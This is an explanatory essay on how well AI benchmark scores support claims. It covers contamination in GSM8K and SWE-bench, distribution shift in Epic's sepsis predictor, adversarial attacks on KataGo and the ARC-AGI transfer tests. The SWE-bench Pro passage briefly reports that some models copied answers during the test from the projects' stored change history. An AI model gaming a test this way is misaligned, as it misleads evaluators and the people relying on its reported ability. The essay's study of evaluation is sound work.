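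A drop of similar size for every model suggests that the new questions are harder. Contamination would normally affect some models more than others, because developers use different training data. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to a selection process that had let in harder photographs. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. A buyer could still have used the old scores to choose between models, but not to predict how many mistakes the chosen model would make.

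A drop in score on new problems is more worrying when only some models show it, because it makes comparisons between models unfair. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, found such a drop when they wrote GSM1k, a set of 1,205 human-written problems, as a substitute for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. To check that the two sets were equally difficult, they gave both to people who had not helped write the new one. In 15 minutes, these people solved an average of 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones. Others tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 22% of the time, slightly above the 20% expected from guessing.

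Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and almost all sizes of Phi and Mistral models showed a drop. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, which points to memorisation. However, *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that such a gap could also arise if the two sets of questions were imperfectly matched or if a model had adapted to the style of the old ones.

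The affected models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models had also been trained on GSM8K problems but could now solve them without relying on memorised answers. They point out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had removed GSM8K from the training data for that model alone.

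### Old questions with new names and numbers

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

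This conclusion was too strong, because 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions, just as 300 envelopes from three people are not 300 independent samples of handwriting. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for this and found a significant change in only eight. They also found that the altered questions contained larger numbers on average, which can make the arithmetic harder. The larger numbers explained half of the remaining cases.

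Newer models vary in how they respond to such changes. *A2RBench* (2026) reports that replacing the familiar symbols in abstract puzzles lowered GPT-5's score by 17.7 percentage points but Gemini 3 Pro's by only 4.6. As with the ImageNet photographs, a drop can mean either that the model relied on the old wording or that the altered question is harder. Testers therefore need a control, such as human results or a set of questions the model cannot have seen.

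### Private tests and missing information

Testers can also keep the questions secret, as with the private ARC-AGI puzzles or GSM1k when it was new. But Balunovic and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify results on a private test, and that its owners may give some companies access and not others. Good questions are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a partly private test of expert knowledge, offered $500,000 in prizes for them. Testing can also expose the questions. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send their problems to the companies' servers, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked.

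The checks so far do little to detect shortcuts. A fresh set of X-rays from the same two hospitals would be free of contamination, but a model could still use the hospital to predict the answer. To look for shortcuts, a tester can remove the information the system should need and see whether it still scores better than guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, this means deleting the question and leaving only the options. A model that still gets 45% right, when guessing would give 25%, must be using clues in how the options are written.

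In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained networks to detect COVID-19 from what was left. The networks did about as well as with the whole image, so a high score on those image collections was no evidence that a system could recognise the disease.

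### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks that AI companies used for about a year and a half as a standard measure of software engineering skill. Each task comes from a real change to one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the original report of the problem and the project as it was before the change, and has to edit the code. The edited code must pass automatic tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 from an earlier version and rejected those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

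The tasks are much less varied than the phrase "software engineering" suggests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django, and about 87% are bug fixes. Reviewers judged that 39% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, another 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three tasks would take more than four hours. Half of the problems date from 2020 or earlier, so their fixes had been public for years before the companies trained their current models.

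In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is faulty marking. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that was not in the task description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

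The other reason is contamination. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorised. All three could reproduce an original fix or the exact wording of a task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the fix and the wording for one task when prompted with only the task's identification number. This is the strictest form of the missing-information check, because a bug fix can't be worked out from an identification number.

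The two problems make each other worse. A model that has memorised the original fix can also supply the function name that the hidden tests require. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included a detail from Django's later release notes.

Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on the benchmark, according to the *Overview* page of the guide to its system card. It failed about 30 of the 500 tasks, but OpenAI's audit had found serious flaws in about 82, so it must have passed at least 50 or so of the flawed ones. It may have remembered fixes or guessed what the tests checked for, or the flaws may have been less serious than the auditors thought. To test for memorisation, Anthropic estimated how likely each solution was to be memorised and removed those that looked suspicious. The guide's page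 on *Benchmark Contamination* reports that the model kept its lead over the others however strict the filter was. This is better evidence for the ranking than for the 93.9% score.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much familiarity with a project helps models solve tasks in it. They disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it, while keeping each bug and its tests. Every model they tried solved fewer tasks in the disguised projects than in the originals.

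| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the clearest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The new names caused most of the drop in performance. Rewording the problem report alone made almost no difference. In one Django task, a model made the same fix in both versions but needed 217 steps instead of 37, because it could no longer go straight to the right file.

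Disguising the tasks might simply make them harder. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model, and it solved 17.3% with or without the disguise. That is only 19 tasks, so a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The result also doesn't show whether the models had memorised particular fixes or were familiar with the code more generally, as a programmer who knows Django well works faster in it. The distinction hardly matters for a company with private code, since a model would have neither advantage there.

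Contamination seems to matter most for the hardest tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it identified as contaminated and recalculated the scores of the ten best entries. Overall scores fell by at most 11.8% of their value, but scores on tasks of one to four hours fell by more than 20%. The removed tasks may have been easier for other reasons, so these figures are probably upper limits on the effect of contamination.

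Critics have also complained that some problem reports contain the solution. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding that about a third of successful fixes were for such reports. Brand and Denain reply that people who report bugs often suggest a fix, so a realistic test should include these reports. Their argument is sound if the system will work from similar reports, but a score that depends on suggested fixes is weak evidence of how well the system can fix bugs that nobody has diagnosed.

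OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer signs of memorisation. The best score on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied answers during the test from the projects' stored history of changes. Date splits and searches of the training data cannot detect that kind of leak, so a tester has to read the record of what the model did.

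### Clean scores from narrow systems

If a model solved every task in a version of SWE-bench Verified with fair tests and no contamination, the score would support the claim that the model can make small, well-described fixes in popular Python projects. The score would not show that the model can design a new program or work in another language, or even that the projects' maintainers would accept its fixes.

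A system can pass every check in this section and still be narrow, because the checks show only that its score on the kind of case in the test did not come from memorised answers or shortcuts. For example, NIST trained digit readers on Census workers' handwriting. None of the test digits were in the training data, but the readers did far worse on students' digits than on workers' digits.

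## Testing the system under changed conditions

A tester can find out how far a clean score holds beyond cases like those in the test by changing the cases while keeping the task the same. There are four main kinds of change, and the right one depends on the claim being tested.

| Change | Example for a postcode reader | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Envelopes from a region or a scanner absent from the training data | The reader works in new places or with new equipment |
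| New mix of cases | The same styles of handwriting, but a larger share from elderly writers | The reader serves every group of users well |
| Changed relation between input and answer | A shape that means 7 in the United States and 1 in Germany | The reader keeps working when habits or definitions differ |
| Inputs chosen by an opponent | Digits that someone has altered until the reader gets them wrong | The reader is safe to use where people gain from its mistakes |

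Testers can collect new inputs from the world or generate them by computer. Adding artificial fog or noise to existing pictures is easy, and the tester can control the size of the change, but the results are a weak substitute for pictures from a new place. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets, on which large performance gaps remained even for methods that did very well on artificial changes. Showing that a system works in new hospitals therefore requires data from hospitals that were not in its training set.

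If the mix of cases changes but accuracy within each group stays the same, the tester can reweight the existing group scores to estimate overall accuracy, as in the 50-state example.

A system's accuracy can suffer most when the relation between input and answer changes. Researchers often study this with Colored MNIST, a version of the digit benchmark in which colour helps to predict the answer. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a test where colour predicts the right answer in two sets of digits and the wrong one in a third. Systems trained with standard methods were accurate on the first two sets and did badly on the third. Such a test shows whether a system relies on an unstable clue, but it is unfair if nothing in the input determines the answer. For example, a German 1 and an American 7 can have the same shape, so a system would have to know the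 country to tell them apart.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to measure the effect of a change. A tester can score each group of cases separately, compare average scores on old and shifted data, or make a small change to a single case and check whether the answer changes when it should not. Comparing single cases can reveal problems that averages miss. For example, a system that gets 80% right before and after a change may have changed its answers to as many as 40% of the questions.

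### What an average conceals

Suppose a system is right in 98% of cases in a group that makes up nine-tenths of its work, and in 68% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 88.2% + 6.8% = 95%.

A buyer who sees only the overall accuracy of 95% cannot tell that the system gets nearly a third of the smaller group's cases wrong. That group makes up a tenth of the cases but accounts for 64% of the mistakes. If it grew to half of the cases, the system's overall accuracy would fall to 83%, even though its accuracy on each group had not changed.

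*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) found gaps of this size in systems that detect fake news on Chinese social media. One system had an average accuracy of 88.65%, but its accuracy ranged from 97.37% on military stories to 75.00% on science. Two others averaged 91.58% and 91.63%, but scored 86.96% and 89.66% on their worst topics. A buyer who cared about every topic would have had a reason to prefer the second of these, but could not have seen it from the averages alone.

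Small samples make a worst-group score unreliable. If a system is 90% accurate in each of ten groups and the tester draws 100 cases from each, chance alone will usually push the lowest score down to about 85%. The tester should draw a second sample from a group before concluding that the system fails there. The score also covers only the groups that somebody thought to list.

### A sepsis predictor in new hospitals

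Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals, offers a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version. Epic reported that this version scored between 76% and 83% on the ranking measure used for the X-ray detector in the previous section.

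Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. It scored 63%, where guessing would score 50%. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. When it raised an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

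Singh did not think Epic's analysis was mistaken. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official clinical criteria and ignored any risk score produced after a clinician had intervened. A model that recognises sepsis only once the doctor has begun treating it can do well by Epic's definition but gives no useful warning. The Michigan test therefore changed what counted as a correct prediction as well as the hospital, and the drop from Epic's figures reflects both changes.

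Later tests at other hospitals gave similar results. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and 922,754 patients and found a score of 65%. In one study of nine hospitals, the score ranged from 54% to 72%, so a single hospital could have learned little about its own likely score from even an accurate national average.

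In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

| Health system | Score | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
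|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and this time Epic's own figures of 83% to 86% were close to what outsiders measured. But all four health systems had tuned the model first, so the results suggest that it works after local tuning but don't show how well it would work straight after installation. The thresholds also differed so much between hospitals that one could not safely use another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

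Wong and colleagues also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the model caught from 60% to about 42%.

A second study of the new version shows how much its score depends on the definition of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the model silently during 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. The same predictions scored 85% under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition, 89% under the usual research definition and 94% under one based on Medicare's quality rules.

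The mix of patients mattered even more. Under the research definition, the score was 89% for all visits but only 75% for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits were by emergency patients who then went home, and very few of them had sepsis. These patients are easy to rank below the seriously ill, which raises the overall score. A ward doctor needs the model to distinguish admitted patients with sepsis from those without it, which it did much less well.

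### Equal scores, different models

Billing codes would have much the same misleading effect on any model trained on them. D'Amour and colleagues describe a less predictable problem, which they call *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases but behave differently elsewhere. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used at the start of training, then determine which of these models the developer gets.

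Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. The forecast depends on two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/D.

The early data reveal this difference but not the two numbers behind it. A disease with β = 1.2 and D = 1 grows at a rate of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and a disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. At first their curves look the same. Later they separate, because the largest share of the population infected at one time is

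1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = β × D.

For the first disease, R is 1.2 and about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak. For the second, R is 3 and about 30% is infected at the peak. Both versions would pass a test on early data that the forecaster had held back. To choose between them, the forecaster needs other information, such as a study of how long patients stay infectious.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from the genes of mostly British people, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The predictors did about equally well on held-out British people, but their results varied widely on people from other backgrounds. The correlation between their rankings on the two groups was 0.135, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, so choosing the best predictor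 on the British test would have been little better than choosing at random for people from other backgrounds.

In another experiment, 50 image networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training scored 75.9% on the standard test, give or take 0.11 points, but differed in how well they performed under distribution shift. A vendor that retrains its system every month may therefore deliver a less robust version without any change in the held-out score, so buyers should repeat their tests under changed conditions for each new version. Testing several separately trained copies also helps locate the fault, since a similar drop in every copy points to the training data, while a large spread between copies points to underspecification.

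### When old scores predict new ones

Held-out scores are often more informative than these examples suggest. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on held-out cases with its accuracy on shifted ones. For many shifts, the results lay close to a straight line once the researchers rescaled both accuracies to spread out values near 100%, so that an improvement from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%.

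The line's R² (the share of the variation between models that it accounts for) was 0.996 for ImageNet models on newly collected photographs and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. The relation held across very different types of model, and more training data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not above it.

The researchers also worked out why a line might appear. In their simplest mathematical model, a shift reduces the useful signal in each case to a fraction α of its old strength and multiplies the noise by γ. The line then has a slope of about α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, accuracy falls from 95% on old cases to about 88% on new ones for one model, and from 99% to about 95% for a better model, which stays ahead and loses less. A buyer would need to know the slope to predict a new score from an old one.

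Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including an important one in medicine. They trained models to find cancer in tissue slides from several hospitals and tested them on slides from a new one. Models with 95% accuracy at the old hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue caused much of the shift. In another exception, small photographs with random noise added, R² was only 0.44.

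Models that do better on the old distribution can do worse on the shifted one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports this reversal with coloured digits and satellite images when many training labels were wrong and the models learned them anyway. In the satellite experiment, the usual positive relation returned when the researchers removed the wrong labels or stopped training before the models had learned them.

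The evidence for a line and the evidence for underspecification are compatible. A line can fit well across models that range from poor to excellent, while the few best models, which have nearly equal old scores, still differ in robustness. A buyer usually has to choose between those few. There is also no reliable way to know beforehand whether results under a new shift will follow the line. Old scores are reasonable evidence for drawing up a shortlist, but a hospital should still test the shortlisted systems on its own slides.

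### Harmless rewording

For language models, the simplest change is to ask the same question in different words, since most benchmarks word each question only one way. A good test changes only the wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes rewording almost 54,000 benchmark questions for such a test while keeping the answer options in their original order.

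Small models can be sensitive to rewording. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with about seven billion parameters each lost between 6 and 10 percentage points of accuracy on reworded science questions. The model that was more accurate on the original questions lost about as much as the other. *RoParQ* (2025) compared models of many sizes and found that larger ones were usually more consistent, although gaps remained. Training on reworded questions made small models nearly as consistent as much larger ones.

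By late 2026 the best models seemed to have closed most of this gap. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four current models short dilemmas about a living being and an object, and asked which to deal with first. An AI system reworded 285 of the dilemmas, and the researchers dropped 23 because a judge either found that the meaning had changed or gave no valid verdict. On the remaining 262, no model's choices shifted by a statistically reliable amount. A test of this size could still miss a small effect. If a tenth of a model's answers had changed, some in each direction, a net shift of three percentage points would have been hard to tell from chance. The researchers limit their conclusion to the kind of rewording they tried.

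In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 argues that current models cope even with misspelt or entirely rephrased questions, and that generalisation is best seen as a matter of distance from the training data. On that view, rewording a question moves it only a very short distance. Passing a rewording test is now weak evidence of generality, although failing one is a serious warning about a system. Changing the symbols in abstract puzzles, which lowered GPT-5's score in A2RBench, moves them further from the training data.

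### A superhuman Go program and its opponents

Unlike circumstance or a neutral tester, an opponent looks for the inputs on which a system does worst. The clearest study of this concerns Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human when it examines thousands of positions before each move.

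In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up how it would respond to any position, but could not see its internal numbers. The attacker's first strategy got KataGo to end the game too early, but this worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. The researchers blocked that strategy with a simple rule and trained the attacker again.

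The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 positions per move, after training with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Letting KataGo examine ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, only reduced the attacker's wins to 72% of 50 games.

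The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. It wins because KataGo misjudges rings of stones, a weakness that people can also exploit. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the method from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the flaw. Playing more ordinary games would have been a very inefficient way to find it, whereas in these matches the opponent chose the kinds of positions KataGo faced.

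KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against one of the retrained versions. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against that version, even when KataGo searched much more deeply.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

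- **More practice with rings.** KataGo's developers kept adding such positions to its training. A new attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move. Another found a flaw unrelated to rings and won 91% against an earlier version at 512 positions.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier attackers, but the last one won 42% of games at 65,536 positions.
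- **A different network design.** The researchers trained a strong program on a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently from KataGo's. An adapted attacker beat it in 78% of games.

Each defence increased the compute needed for an attack, and training against a known attack was effective and took little compute. But the programs did not generalise from the rings they had trained on to slightly different ones, which human players find no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the common cause, because playing only opponents like itself gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions.

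KataGo still beats professionals in normal games, and its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones matters little to someone who uses it to review those games. It can still be called stronger than any human in ordinary play, but it is not a generalised solution to Go, because the problem includes every legal position and amateurs can handle some that KataGo cannot. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the result does not show that every strong system has a flaw this easy to exploit.

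How much the flaw matters depends on who would benefit from it. Few people gain from a misread postcode, so a postal service can reasonably test its system on random samples of mail. A system that blocks fraud normally faces opponents, so its ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform once they adapt. Since no test can cover every possible attack, a claim of robustness should state how much effort it assumes an attacker will make. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by the computing needed to train a successful attacker. After the nine rounds of defence, a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. These results support a claim that the program resists that attacker at 4,096 positions per move, but not that it resists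 another attacker, trained with more computing, which won 42% of games at 65,536.

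## Testing the system on tasks it has never met

A claim that a system can learn new kinds of task requires a test of transfer, in which the task itself is new. A strange ring of stones in Go or a reworded question only varies a familiar task. Suppose a postal service wants to know how quickly a machine reader can learn an unfamiliar alphabet. An invented alphabet is safer than a real one, which the vendor may already have used in training. The test should also require little outside knowledge, because a reader that knows the street names can guess much of an address without learning the script. Clerks should learn the same alphabet from the same examples, so that the tester can compare how many examples they and the reader each needed. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether 50 examples is many or few.

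The ARC-AGI series is the best-developed set of tests of this kind. Chollet began it in 2019 to accompany his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs it.

### Grid puzzles and the effect of practice

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one does not help with another.

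The puzzles remained hard for five years. The winner of the first contest in 2020 solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's technical paper on its third test. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best score on the private puzzles had risen from 33% to 55.5% that year. Training language models on more text had helped little. The breakthrough came with systems that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3.

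ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the same format but requires longer chains of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on average for one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the older ones. The top score in that year's contest was 24% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In December 2026, four teams passed 85%, and the best reached 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). ARC Prize allows no internet access during contest runs, so none of these teams could use a commercial model such as GPT or Claude.

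It is hard to tell how much of this rise reflects faster learning. The scoring puzzles were secret, but they were similar to the published ones. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer could exploit this similarity by asking a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same style, keeping the solutions that a program confirms, and training the model on them. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of that type would be new to the model.

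The paper argues that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta. ARC-AGI uses that colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, though it does not show how much the score depended on that training. A search of the training data for the secret puzzles might have found nothing, because a model can practise on similar puzzles without seeing the secret ones.

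### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games from the Foundation's own studio. The screen is a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys to press and may be able to undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The prompt instructs a model to play a game and win, but doesn't explain what counts as winning or what the keys do. The model has to work these out by trying things, then use what it learned on an easy opening level to get through harder ones.

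The games contain no letters, digits or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If one existed, the games probably had too much in common. The designers also ran up to a million random moves to check that no level after the easy opening one could be completed by luck alone.

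Only 25 games are public. The Foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its contest. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less than practice on published puzzles did. A developer could still make thousands of similar games without instructions and train a model on them, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

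### People on the same games

The Foundation paid members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received no instructions, and each could try a game only once. About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

Every game in ARC-AGI-3 is within reach of some people, but a typical person finishes fewer than half. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the launch results as "Humans score 100%", which doesn't describe a typical person's performance. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the public games, which are the easier ones. Players finished them in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings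 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games under the official scoring rule. A system that scores 60% may therefore be doing better than most people.

### Counting actions

The score for a level compares the number of actions the system took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h/a)².

If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, its score is (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. If it takes 20, the score is 25%. Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error heavily. To save money, the Foundation stops commercial models at five times the baseline, so one that needed 100 actions would be stopped after 50 and score nothing.

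Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. Suppose one system completes three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck, while another completes all five but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline. The first system scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, and the second scores 25%. The Foundation may reasonably prefer the first system because it wants to measure efficient learning, but a buyer who needs the job finished would prefer the second.

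The ARC Prize Foundation changed the scoring rule soon after the launch. The baseline had been the second-best of about ten players, and the score for each level was capped at 100%. The Foundation found that on at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the lowest number of actions unattainable, and that a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100% overall. By April 2026 the baseline was the median among players who had completed the level, and the cap was 115% for a level but still 100% for a whole game. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.) The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

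The new baseline is less demanding, but it still excludes everyone who failed the level. If only 2 of 12 players finish a game, the baseline for its last level comes from those two.

The score counts only moves in the game. A system can reason for any length of time between moves, and its earlier training does not count against it. In terms of Chollet's definition, the test measures how much experience a system needs on a new task. The games require very little prior knowledge and are designed to limit its effect, but the test cannot measure how much of it a system already has.

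### From under 1% to a full score

At launch, the four leading models that the Foundation tested all scored below 1%. Two successors, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose within months. The table takes its September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and its December figures from Faisal. The standard harness is the same for every model, and the provider's harness uses the memory features that the developer built for its model.

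| Model | Results published (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra, run with its provider's harness at the highest reasoning setting, took fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The ARC Prize Foundation found that once the best models understood how a game worked, they generally needed about as few actions as people did. It had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games.

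This is strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this type quickly. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas the Foundation paid people about $13 per attempted game. By the rule of three, even a perfect run on all 55 games leaves room for failure on about 5% of further games, and that estimate applies only to games from the same studio with the same design rules.

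### Whose competence is it?

The gap between Astra's two scores comes mostly from how much the model could remember. In the standard harness, a model's visible reply carries over to the next turn, but its private reasoning does not. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every move, and that it could no longer see its earliest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the private reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

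Astra benefited even more. In its provider's harness, it scored 96.7% with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the harness mattered more than the reasoning. It also calls the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% unfair, because the two models used different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

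The headline of TNW's article is overstated, though. Sol had much the same memory features in OpenAI's experiment and scored only 38.3%, on easier games. The provider's harness contains no advice about how to play, so the rest of the improvement must have come from the model. Human players also remember their plans from one move to the next, so taking that ability away from a model makes the test less like the one people took.

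The standard score is still worth reporting. Outsiders cannot read the private reasoning that a provider's harness preserves, and each provider's harness is different. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. It now publishes both results. A customer who will use Astra with its normal memory should care more about the higher score, but someone building a product with different memory software can't assume they will get the same result.

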